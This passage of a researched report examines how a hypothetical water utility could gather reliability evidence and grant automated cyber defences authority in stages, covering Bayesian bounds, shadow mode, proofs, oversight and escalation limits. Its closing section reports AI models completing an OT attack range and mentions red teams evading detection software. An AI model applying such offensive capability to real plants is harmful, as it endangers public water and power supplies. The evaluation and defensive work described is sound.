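These limits come from scarce evidence, so better statistics cannot remove them. Littlewood and Strigini proposed designing the surrounding system so that the software does not have to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time set one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability that could be claimed for safety-critical software, so other equipment had to provide the rest of the protection. The water company's tanks and local controllers have the same role.

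### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before the pilot, the water company's engineers have already read the supplier's test results and perhaps some of the code. Bayesian inference can combine that knowledge with the pilot's record, but the textbook method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all those probabilities. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observed that people judge probabilities well when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software experts get little such feedback because they see few products and seldom learn a product's true failure rate.

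Conservative Bayesian inference asks the expert for only one or two beliefs that they can defend, then calculates the worst conclusion consistent with them. In the simplest version, the belief is a probability *P* that the software contains no fault capable of causing the failure in question. If there is such a fault, the software fails with some unknown probability *q* on each trial. After *n* trials without failure, the probability of *m* more is

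*R* = [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The denominator is the probability of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the probability that the record stays clean through the next *m* trials as well. The assessor then uses whichever *q* makes *R* smallest. This worst case is an intermediate value, because with a very high *q* the fault would already have appeared, and with a very low *q* it would do little harm in future. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that a more complicated belief with the same *P* cannot give a lower *R*.

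If the automation had a 50% chance of being failure-free before the pilot, a pilot without failures implies at least about an 83% chance that an equally long future period will also pass without one. For a pilot of 1,800 station-days, the worst case behind that figure is a system that fails about once every 2,000 station-days, which would have a 41% chance of completing the pilot without failing. If the initial chance is 90%, the minimum rises from 83% to about 97%.

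This version suits a failure that is more serious than an ordinary false action and that a simple design might exclude altogether. For example, the small program that operates the disconnection switch might have a fault that stops the pumps. The company's engineers could examine that program closely enough to form a defensible view of *P*. This version does not suit ordinary false actions, because harmless traffic will sometimes look suspicious and nobody could reasonably believe that the detection software will never make a mistake.

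### Extending a pilot in stages

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests cannot justify confidence in every flight an aircraft type will ever make. They may justify confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this argument into a method for planning deployment. They calculated how large *P* must be to support a given amount of future operation:

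| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | *P* needed for 90% confidence of no failure | *P* needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 72% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% |

In the bottom row, the company would need to be almost as confident before the pilot as it wants to be afterwards, because a short trial provides very little evidence about a period a hundred times longer.

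Suppose the company's engineers put *P* at 67% for a fault that stops the pumps, and the pilot passes without one. The company can then be at least 90% confident that another 1,800 station-days will pass without one, which is enough to run 20 stations for 90 days. If they do, it will have completed 3,600 trouble-free station-days and can run 40 stations for the next 90 days. If it keeps doubling the number of stations after each trouble-free stage, it will complete the 160-station stage about a year after the original pilot ended.

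The 90% guarantee applies to each stage separately. For the whole four-stage expansion, the same formula gives a worst-case probability of about 73% of no failures. The method makes the risk at each stage explicit, but the company still has to check that the possible harm at that stage is acceptable.

Growth also shortens the future period that past operation can support. If past operation supports *k* times as much future operation, and the company adds stations at a constant rate from the start, Bishop and colleagues' formula gives the time covered as √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed. With *k* = 1, a year of steady growth supports only about five more months.

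The weakest part of the method is *P*, because carefully developed software has failed badly. Early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, offered a simple way to include this kind of doubt. If an assessor has confidence *p*L that the failure probability is no higher than *q*L, and believes that it could be as high as *q*H if the claim is wrong, the risk on the next demand is at most

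*p*L × *q*L + (1 − *p*L) × *q*H

In their example, an assessor is 99% sure that the failure probability is at most one in a billion but thinks it could be one in 1,000 if the safety case is mistaken. The bound is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Claiming a lower failure probability would barely lower the bound. To lower it substantially, the company would have to reduce the chance that its safety case is wrong or limit how bad the result could be if it is.

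A failure at any stage disproves the belief that the software has no such fault, and the simple method then gives no confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the approach to records that include failures. Confidence can recover as the software runs longer without failing, but only if the assessor started with more detailed beliefs about the failure rate.

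### What breaks the inference

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the software will meet later. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. The number of independent trials in the water company's pilot depends on what would trigger a fault:

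| Trigger | Trials in the pilot | Worst case still consistent with a clean pilot (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic that varies by station and by day | 1,800 station-days | One failure per 600 station-days |
| An event that reaches every station on the same day, such as an expired security certificate | 180 days | One failure per 60 days, at all stations together |
| A permanent feature of a station, such as an old controller | 10 stations | About 50 of the other 190 stations affected |
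| A faulty monthly update | 6 updates | 39% of updates faulty |

The last two rows use exact calculations because the approximation 3/*n* is too rough for such small numbers. The headline figure of 1,800 trials is most misleading for a fault shared between stations, because such a fault could also overwhelm the repair crews.

After a software update, the pilot's record strictly speaking applies only to the old version. If the company installs a new version every month, each version accumulates only 300 station-days at ten stations. The upper bound on false actions for that version is then two a day across the full network. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence over from one version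 to the next, but they rely on an argument that the new version is an improvement, which the supplier would have to support with tests of what changed.

The row for stations assumes that the company chose its ten at random. If it picked the easiest sites to keep the pilot safe, the calculation does not apply to the rest. Evidence from one setting can still be useful in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of driverless vehicles moving to an area with fewer adverse situations. With 200 failure-free trials in the new area, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence from 84% to 90%, and further trials in the old area would have added little. If the water company started with its easiest stations, it would be moving to harder ones, so it would have less reason to apply its pilot evidence to them.

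A pilot may never test the automation under rare conditions. One that runs from October to March includes no summer drought, however many station-days it records. Running it for a full year would cover every season but would probably miss a flood that comes once in twenty years.

Attackers are even harder to treat as random trials, because they choose what to do next. An attacker who can buy the detection software can practice on a copy until it no longer detects the intrusion. The software's success against last year's attackers is then of little use in estimating how often it will miss this attacker.

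### Shadow mode

Before letting the software act, the company can run it in shadow mode, in which it monitors live traffic and records when it would have cut a connection. Since the software cannot disconnect anything in this mode, the company could run it at all 200 stations and collect 36,000 station-days of data in 180 days. If the software recorded no false actions, the upper bound on their rate would be one per 12,000 station-days, or one every 60 days across the network. That is a twentieth of the bound from the ten-station pilot.

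Shadow mode measures false actions well because almost all traffic is harmless and the software records every disconnection it would have made. Staff can then check whether each one was justified. The company can also replay old traffic through a new version of the software overnight, which partly solves the problem of monthly updates.

A missed attack leaves no record in the software's log, so six months without an alarm could mean either that nobody attacked or that the software missed an attack. Only a real attack tests whether the software can detect one, so the evidence should be counted in attacks rather than station-days. Detecting three attacks out of three shows, at 95% confidence, only that the software misses no more than about 63% of attacks. The nuclear industry's standard for weld inspection, a 90% detection rate demonstrated at the same confidence, would require the software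 to detect 29 attacks in a row.

### Evidence that can supplement operating time

#### Simulation and fault injection

Simulation can reproduce conditions that a pilot is too short to encounter, such as a flood during a busy night for the repair crews. It can also run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and can be tested ten times a second, would need only 16 days of testing to reach a reliability target that is impractical to test for in flight controls. They added that testers must determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

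Simulation does not prove that real stations behave like simulated ones. The company can check this by simulating each planned disconnection before the pilot team carries it out, then comparing the two results.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. They might cut the power during a disconnection, corrupt a message or silence an alarm. This produces many trials of events that would otherwise be rare. If the company disconnects stations 300 times and the local controller takes over every time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the chance of a failed takeover. Spreading these tests over all 200 stations would also expose old controllers that a ten-station pilot might miss.

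The company can combine this figure with its shadow-mode result. If false disconnections happen at most once every 60 days and at most 1% of them stop the pumps, a false disconnection would stop a station's pumps at most once in 6,000 days, or about 16 years. Either bound could be wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%. The multiplication assumes that local control is as reliable after a false disconnection as after a planned one. That may be untrue if false disconnections tend to happen during maintenance, when a contractor has left the controller in an unusual state. Fault injection also can't cover faults that nobody thought to inject.

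#### Attack exercises

Attack exercises address the main gap in shadow mode. The company hires a team to break into test equipment or, under strict supervision, a live station, and counts how many intrusions the software detects. Detecting all 29 of 29 intrusions would nominally meet the 90% standard, but 29 variations on one technique are closer to one trial than to 29 independent ones. The result also applies only to attackers who use methods like the team's.

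The exercise is more informative if the team has a copy of the software and time to adapt to it. A successful evasion reveals a specific weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that this team could not evade detection in the time it had. The company therefore learns more from the methods that worked than from the detection rate, and it should repeat the exercise as attackers' tools improve.

#### Machine-checked proof

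A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those that will never come up in a pilot. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no examples yet. Proofs were long, and people made mistakes in them. Proof-checking software catches most of the mistakes, and AI has now greatly reduced the work of writing proofs.

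Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash. A fuzz test can only sample the possible inputs, whereas the proofs cover all of them up to a size limit. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

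The proofs reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) establish a narrow property. They show that each of 239 test programs, given inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that its answer is correct. They also apply only to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. The restriction to RISC-V is already easing. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof covering the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86.

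Proving even a narrow property can be valuable. The CrowdStrike outage began with a memory error, and trying to prove that no detection rule could cause such an error would have failed at the missing 21st input, revealing the flaw. The existing proofs would not have covered Falcon, which runs in the Windows kernel, but they show that such proofs are becoming practical.

A proof still depends on a correct description of the system and of what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right model and specification. If the switch in the model always opens on command, the proof will hold even at a station where the real switch has rusted shut.

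The water company could write a precise specification for the program that controls disconnections, for example that it must never disconnect a station outside the approved list or more than two stations in an hour. A proof that the program meets this specification would cover rare conditions and hostile inputs as well as ordinary days, and the company could repeat the proof for each update. A proof that the program cannot send a command that stops the pumps would justify a higher *P* in the Bayesian calculation. Raising *P* from 82% to 92% would extend the period that a trouble-free pilot supports, at 95% confidence, from 1,800 station-days to 9,000.

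The detection software is different because nobody can write down exactly which traffic is an attack. An intruder using an engineer's stolen password may send the same commands the engineer would. A proof could show that the software will process those commands without crashing, but not that it will recognise the intruder.

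## Automated cyber defences: from watching to acting

The harm a detection error can do depends on what the software is allowed to do next. Software that can only alert the control room can be wrong every day without anyone losing water, but the company needs much better evidence before relying on software that can cut network connections.

### How an automated defence works

An automated defence collects data, assesses whether the data indicate an attack, and responds. Collection is usually passive. A network switch at the pumping station copies each message to the software, which adds no traffic of its own. The software may also use door alarms, login records and pump readings.

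These extra sources matter because control equipment reveals little about an attack. *Cyber-intrusion Auto-response and Policy Management System (CAPMS)* (2015) is the final report of a project by the communications company ViaSat and two American utilities, Duke Energy and Southern California Edison. The team staged attacks on test versions of grid control systems. In most cases the control systems reported nothing abnormal. They often gave the misleading report that a device had lost its connection.

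The software can check the data for known attack patterns, compare traffic with a record of normal traffic, or compare commands with a model of how the plant should behave. The last method offers some protection against stolen passwords, because an order to start a pump when the tank is already full is suspicious whoever sends it.

The software can then respond in several ways, which differ in what they cost when the alarm is false:

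- An alert takes up staff time.
- Blocking traffic from one address may stop a contractor's work or silence a sensor.
- Isolating a network segment cuts everything that crosses its boundary, including the control room's view of the site.
- Restoring a known good state means reloading saved settings or programs. This removes an intruder's changes but also any legitimate ones made since the last save, and the controller may stop working while it restarts.

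CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, so that an AI system has no standing access to it. Monitoring software fits this design easily, but software that responds to attacks needs a route into the network, which an intruder could take over. The water company could reduce this risk by letting the software operate only the switch on a station's outside connection, with no path to the pump controller.

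### Why operators preferred passive monitoring

Security testers often start with a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to see which devices answer. This is normally harmless on an office network, but *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005) reports three accidents in which testing disrupted control systems. During one ping sweep, a nine-foot robot arm that had been on standby swung through 180 degrees. The person in the room was out of reach. Another sweep froze a system that made integrated circuits and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. At a gas utility, consultants testing the office network strayed into the control system and locked it up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

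Control equipment often had old processors, slow networks and communication software that mishandled unusual messages. Duggan therefore advised testers to read the records in network switches, trace cables by hand, listen passively to network traffic and run scans only on duplicate equipment. The cases are more than twenty years old and Duggan does not name the sites, but the caution remains reasonable because OT stays in service for so long.

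*Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways that even ordinary protective measures can create hazards. Locking an account after three wrong passwords stops an attacker from guessing, but in one case it kept operators out of a building's controls during an emergency. Flawed security updates to Advantech WebAccess, a program for supervising industrial equipment, created ways to bypass its login and forced unplanned downtime. In some real-time control systems, setting up an encrypted connection took longer than the 100 milliseconds the safety functions allowed.

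Jablonski and colleagues attribute the conflict to different ideas of a safe failure. Security equipment often "fails secure", meaning it denies access when something goes wrong. Physical equipment may need to do the opposite, for example by releasing pressure or allowing manual control. Their list gives each case only a line or two and does not show how common such failures are. Still, the risk they identify applies to the water company's plan, because cutting a connection is a fail-secure response and is safe only if the station can run without the connection.

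German guidance on attack detection has gone further towards automation. Deutsche Krankenhausgesellschaft (2023), the German hospital federation, interprets it as calling for detection and response to be as automated as possible without endangering the critical service. In its *Stellungnahme zum Community Draft der Orientierungshilfe zum Einsatz von Systemen zur Angriffserkennung*, TH Brandenburg objected that an earlier draft made automatic response the rule and expected operators to justify manual intervention. It said that this contradicted the normal practice of putting availability first, and that researchers had not studied the effects of automatic response enough. genua (2023), which sells a detection product, argued that automatic response must be possible at least in less critical areas, which leaves room for people to decide where a mistake would do most harm.

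### Five steps of authority

An operator can increase the software's authority gradually. CES-21 (2019), the final report of a Californian research programme on automated response, recommended deployment in stages. For the water company, the stages might look like this:

| Step | What the software may do | Evidence needed to reach this step | Trigger for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record when it would have cut a connection | Tests on a replica station show that it does not disturb the controller | It slows or interrupts normal traffic |
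| Advice | Alert staff and recommend a disconnection | Its record covers maintenance and bad weather, with few enough false alarms for staff to investigate each one | Staff cannot keep up with the alarms |
| Action after approval | Prepare a disconnection and carry it out when someone agrees | Staff accept sound recommendations and reject unsound ones, including fakes planted as a test | Staff approve a planted error or regularly answer too late |
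| Automatic action within limits | Disconnect up to two stations for up to 30 minutes | Local control takes over in repeated tests, and exercises show that waiting for approval lets intruders do damage | A station stops pumping, the software exceeds a limit, or the supplier changes it without a retest |
| Wider automatic action | Disconnect more stations, or for longer | A good record at the previous step, tests for shared faults, and enough crews for the larger worst case | Several false disconnections happen at once, or tanks run low |

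Before it starts, the company should agree on its definition of a false action and the triggers for stepping back. It can step back by returning the software to giving advice instead of switching it off, so that the company keeps collecting the evidence it needs to find the fault.

These steps resemble a scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The paper distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another. In shadow mode, for instance, the water company's software would collect and analyse traffic automatically but leave every action to people.

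Their scale for choosing and carrying out actions has ten levels. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, which corresponds to advice. At level 5 it acts if a person approves. At level 6 a person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. From level 8 upwards it may act without informing anyone, and at level 10 it decides and acts without involving people at all. The water company should go no higher than level 7, because someone must always know when a station is disconnected and check that its pumps are running.

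Level 6 is missing from the table but could be a useful intermediate step. At this level, the software could announce that it will cut a connection in two minutes unless someone objects. An employee who knows about a contractor's visit could prevent the cut, and the station would still be protected if nobody answered.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a level of automation first by its effect on people, including their workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They considered high automation more suitable for gathering and analysing information than for making risky decisions. Kelsey Collington and colleagues take a similar view in an article for BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. They advise operators to divide a system into small tasks and decide for each one whether more automation is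 feasible.

### One attack among 365 million events

Even a very accurate detector is unreliable when attacks are rare. Suppose the software examines a million events a day across the 200 stations, wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, and always detects the one real attack that occurs each year.

The software then raises ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, and one true alarm. The probability that any given alarm is real is

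1 / (1 + 3,650) ≈ 0.03%

For an alarm to have an even chance of being real, the software could wrongly flag only one event in 365 million.

Software that completed the ten-station pilot without a false disconnection would probably do better than this. But that result would not rule out one false disconnection every three days across the full network, or about 120 for each real attack.

Whether automatic action is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the cost of each false action. Suppose that stopping the yearly attack saves the company £1 million. With 3,650 false alarms a year, automatic action pays only if each false action costs less than about £274. If a crew has to visit the station to reconnect it, at £600 a visit, the false actions cost about £2.2 million a year, more than the defence saves. If the connection returns by itself after 30 minutes and each interruption costs £5 in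 staff attention, they cost about £18,000 a year.

A timed reconnection protects the station less, because an intruder can wait half an hour. If the suspicious traffic resumed, the software could disconnect the station again, up to the pilot's limit on repeated disconnections.

The automatic response with the smallest downside is often closer monitoring. In the CAPMS project's test at Southern California Edison, the system normally checked every 12 hours whether anyone had tampered with a device. If it detected unauthorised access to the substation, it began checking every 60 seconds. The more frequent checks could reveal tampering hours earlier, and a false alarm would use only a little computing time. CES-21 likewise concluded that a response can consist of collecting more data or alerting staff, without changing the control system.

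Combining independent evidence also reduces false alarms. In a simulated attack on a microgrid, a small network that can run separately from the main grid, the CAPMS team combined gunshot detection with perimeter alarms. A hunter nearby or a technician who tripped a motion sensor would not count as an intrusion, but someone who shot off a lock and entered would. If the water company added a second check that wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 1,000, its 3,650 false alarms a year would fall to about four. The real improvement would be smaller, because an engineer making an urgent repair at night could cause both unusual traffic and a door alarm.

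### The guidance from CISA and its partners

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners has four principles for operators: to understand AI, to consider whether they need it, to set up governance and testing, and to build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. It covers AI throughout OT, so operators must work out for themselves how some of it applies to cyber defence.

The agencies want an operator to check first whether an established tool would do the job. In their example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets its targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare enough not to wear out staff. The water company could follow this advice by comparing the detection software with a simple rule, such as refusing all unscheduled remote logins.

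Suppliers should disclose which AI features their products contain and where the models run, and tell customers if they discover that the AI may act inappropriately. The operator should control when AI features are on. The agencies advise asking whether a product can work on site without constant internet access. This is essential for the water company, because software running in a supplier's cloud would lose contact with any station it disconnected.

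Testing should begin on equipment built for the purpose, then move to realistic systems with real hardware before anyone tries the AI in live operation. The operator should log the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell who or what made a change.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision. They warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. Where AI changes control logic, operators can use safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must intervene. Operators should also set performance thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

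This advice permits automatic action but gives operators little help in deciding when to allow it. The agencies do not specify an acceptable rate of false actions or a maximum time for a person to respond. Their table of uses places autonomous defence on business networks, away from the equipment. An operator that wants software to isolate a pumping station has to set both limits itself.

### Action limits and escalation thresholds

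Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) make a more specific proposal in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a Canadian policy paper. They argue that some defences must act before anyone could approve the action, so people should control them in advance, through their design. Each system would have an "autonomy envelope", a set of written limits on its actions, and "escalation thresholds" beyond which it must involve a person.

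The action limits list what the system may do automatically, what it must never touch, how long an action may last without renewal by a person, and what state the system enters if its sensors fail or its confidence drops. For an electricity substation, they might allow the software to isolate part of the network and filter traffic, but forbid it to change protection relays or operate physical switches without human authorisation.

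For the water company, the limits could allow the software to cut the outside connection at no more than two stations an hour, for 30 minutes each. The software could never alter pump settings or chemical dosing, or disconnect a station with less than four hours of water in its tank. If it could no longer monitor the traffic, it would stop acting and alert staff.

Yazdinejad and colleagues express the escalation thresholds as a rule:

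if *t* > *T*, or confidence < *τ*C, or risk > *τ*R, or externality > *τ*X, then escalate and restrict actions

*t* appears to be how long the automatic action has lasted, with *T* as its limit. Confidence is the software's estimate of how likely it is to have found an attack. Risk is the estimated harm from acting, and externality is the effect on other organisations. Each *τ* is a threshold that the operator and regulators choose.

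Suppose the software cut a station's connection ten minutes ago, with a time limit of 30 minutes. Its confidence is 97%, above the minimum of 95%. The station supplies 1,000 homes, below the risk threshold of 2,500, and no other company depends on it. The software can continue on its own. To then disconnect two larger stations, which would bring the total to 4,000 homes, it needs a person's approval, even though it meets the other three conditions.

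The confidence condition is weaker than it looks because of the base-rate problem. If the supplier trained the model on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, then with the error rates in the earlier example, the model would assign each alarm 99.999% confidence, because only about one alarm in 100,000 is false on such data. In service, every alarm would pass the 95% threshold, even though only one in 3,651 would be real. The company should therefore set the threshold using its own shadow-mode results.

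The rule also doesn't specify what happens while the software waits for an answer. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that it request authorisation or switch to a mode with less authority. At a pumping station, somebody has to decide beforehand whether to keep the connection cut or restore it if nobody answers. Keeping it cut is reasonable while the tank is full and a separate alarm shows that the pumps are working. Once the tank begins to empty, the company needs to send a crew.

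Any one of the four conditions can trigger an escalation, so adding conditions increases the number of calls to staff. The proposal recommends measuring both unnecessary escalations and missed ones, which would show whether the thresholds are set badly. It also requires records that outsiders can check, linking each event to the resulting action and the model version. Both measures are sensible, but the paper supports them with an invented substation attack and does not test them.

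### When human approval comes too late

The main objection to human approval is that it is too slow. Yazdinejad and colleagues write that a smart grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. If so, the person responsible for approving the isolation would see the request only after the failures had spread.

How quickly a defence must act varies greatly between systems. Electrical faults spread in milliseconds, but protection relays already handle them with fixed rules. The paper gives no measurements of how quickly a real intruder causes damage. At a pumping station, stored water gives staff several hours before customers lose their supply, although an intruder might damage a pump sooner by switching it on and off.

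A stronger argument is that staff may have to respond to too many attacks at once. *Cyberdefenses put to test at computer speed*, an E&E News article on trials at Idaho National Laboratory, describes the concern as an attack that comes too fast or in too many places for people to handle. If the water company faced attacks at all 200 stations and one person took a minute to approve each disconnection, the last station would wait three hours and twenty minutes. Letting staff approve a group of stations together would shorten the wait but leave them less time to consider each one.

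Compared with waiting for staff approval, automatic action prevents only the harm that would occur while staff decide. In the earlier example, stopping an attack saved £1 million. If staff answer within ten minutes and can still prevent 90% of the harm, automatic action saves another £100,000. With 3,650 false alarms a year, each false action would have to cost less than about £27 to justify removing the approval step.

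The opposite objection is that automatic isolation may cause the outage. ASD's ACSC (2026), the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that isolation interrupts communication between systems and can affect other utilities. It accepts that complete isolation may not be feasible for an operator with widely scattered sites, which should instead concentrate on protecting the connections that have to stay open.

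Both objections depend on how well a station runs alone. If it works reliably under local control, a false disconnection does little harm and there is no strong reason to wait for approval. Otherwise, automatic disconnection could stop the water supply, and the company should improve the local controller before it considers giving the software more authority.

The company can also automate some disconnections and leave others to people, using the graduated isolation plan from ASD's ACSC to divide them. In the plan's example, three steps come between switching off remote workers' access and complete isolation: disabling remote access from the company's own premises, cutting all connections between OT and other networks, and cutting the less important links between OT networks. Software could reasonably switch off remote workers' access without approval, because doing so by mistake would inconvenience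 only a few engineers. A senior person should decide on complete isolation, because it would affect the whole company and possibly its neighbours.

### Field trials and deployments

Most published trials have tested either detection or automatic responses on replicas. The Californian programme behind CES-21 is one of the largest. The state's utility regulator authorised $35 million for five years of research by three utilities and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, though part of the money went to a separate project on renewable energy. In planned tests, a monitoring device detected simulated attacks and automatically ran a response to hinder or stop them. The team also simulated an attack on the Californian grid similar to the one Ukraine suffered in 2016.

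The utilities had said from the start that they could not introduce automatic response across the grid within the programme's budget and timescale. One part of the research did move from the laboratory into tests at San Diego Gas & Electric's security operations centre. But the final report concluded that operators were "still not comfortable" with automated cyber security, and recommended measuring its risks and involving operators earlier.

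Idaho National Laboratory used the same programme's test equipment to measure delay. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Validation and Measuring Automated Response*, the laboratory examined six automated response systems on four testbeds and proved that they were feasible in OT. This is evidence that software can respond without slowing control messages too much, but it does not measure how often the software would choose the wrong response.

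The CAPMS team let its system take some actions by itself, such as disconnecting a simulated microgrid from the main grid. In many more cases the team judged automatic action unsafe or impractical, so it had the system recommend an action or wait for approval. Sending a security team to a substation always needed approval, because it cost money and depended on information that the software did not have.

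The most striking detection results come from MOSAICS, a defence system for industrial controls that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed with three national laboratories. Johns Hopkins APL (2022) reports that the US Navy used MOSAICS for five days to monitor a 3,000-node network in San Diego, while testers launched 17 attacks on a simulated control station. The trial took place in August 2021 (GovCIO Media, *Navy Pioneers OT Cybersecurity with New Prototype*). The developer claims that MOSAICS detected every attack, with fewer than 1% false positives.

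Detecting all 17 attacks is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the result is still consistent with missing about 16% of similar attacks. The false-positive figure is harder to interpret because the announcement does not state what it is a percentage of. If it means 1% of events, a network with a million events a day could produce up to 10,000 false alarms a day. If it means 1% of alarms, it comes from an exercise with 17 attacks in five days, and false alarms would make up a much larger share on a network that faced one attack a year.

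During the trial, a contractor arrived unannounced and began installing electrical components without authorisation. MOSAICS flagged this as a possible attack, and Johns Hopkins APL presents the incident as proof of the software's practical value. The alert was valuable, but if the software had been able to isolate the equipment automatically, it might have interrupted a service because of a paperwork error. In 2022 the developer still described automated response as a future capability.

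None of these trials measured how often automatic response interrupts a working public service over months or years. An operator considering the fourth or fifth step of authority therefore has to produce most of the evidence itself.

### The limits of human oversight

Requiring approval does not guarantee that anyone will think about the decision. With 3,650 false alarms for each real attack, a person who rejects every alarm without reading it will be right 99.97% of the time. If the software is usually right, staff may instead begin to approve everything. Their record of correct answers does not show whether they are checking in either case.

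The water company could find out by planting realistic test alarms, only some of which deserve approval. It should record how long staff take and what evidence they consult. One test a month would also give staff practice with an event they might otherwise face once in a career.

New tools can increase the workload they are meant to reduce. Collington and colleagues note in their BCS article that cyber security in OT is often an extra duty for people whose main job is to run the plant safely. These staff may see the alarms as a distraction. In the CAPMS demonstrations, false positives were the norm, and the team added a reset button so that staff could quickly quieten the system. Staff need such a button, but if they start pressing it out of habit, the company loses its human check without noticing.

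To counter the loss of manual skills, CISA and its partners advise training staff to run the plant without AI and to check AI output against other evidence, such as temperature, vibration or what they see and hear. For the water company, this means having its night on-call crews regularly run stations from the local panel.

Staff may need these skills for longer than a brief disconnection. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that operators should plan to run safely while isolated for weeks to months. Local controllers might handle the first night, but over several weeks staff would have to adjust settings, record readings and replace failed parts without remote help.

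### Introducing the software during a planned outage

A planned plant outage may be a good time to introduce automated defences. Collington and colleagues argue in the BCS article that upgrades during an outage increase the risk of a cyber incident, which makes extra detection useful. In addition, engineers already have access to the equipment, and a mistaken automated action is less likely to interrupt production.

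However, the same article notes that a plant in normal operation can provide more data for learning what normal traffic looks like, which reduces false alarms. Outage traffic is a poor baseline because contractors connect unfamiliar laptops, engineers change settings, and equipment starts and stops at odd times. Software that learns from this traffic may later treat an intruder's laptop as normal. If it learns from normal operation instead, it may raise alarms throughout the outage.

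It is better to use the outage to install the software and test the fallback, then collect data in shadow mode after the plant returns to service. The operator can try automatic action in a later outage, once it knows how the software behaves both during an outage and in service. Some outages still carry significant risk. A nuclear reactor's fuel needs cooling even after shutdown, so software that might disrupt the cooling system should not have its first live test then.

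The water company has no outage that covers all 200 stations, but it can install the equipment at each station during planned pump maintenance. The software also needs a signal when maintenance is under way. In the CAPMS demonstration, opening the connection to the main grid could be legitimate during a maintenance window, so the team let staff switch off the check for it. The company should set any such exception to expire automatically, because an intruder could exploit one that staff forgot to remove.

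### How AI-enabled attacks change the decision

AI systems' hacking ability grew quickly in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. When AISI first evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology (OT). AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

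An attacker with that success rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real plants differ from the simulation, and failed attempts give defenders a chance to notice the attacker. But when attempts are easy to repeat, it is more dangerous to rely on attacks requiring rare expertise.

More frequent attacks would strengthen the case for automatic action. If the water company faced 50 real attacks a year instead of one, and the false alarm rate stayed the same, there would be 73 false alarms for each real attack instead of 3,650. If stopping each attack still saved £1 million, automatic action would save money as long as each false action cost less than about £13,700, up from £274. Faster attacks would also do more harm while staff decide.

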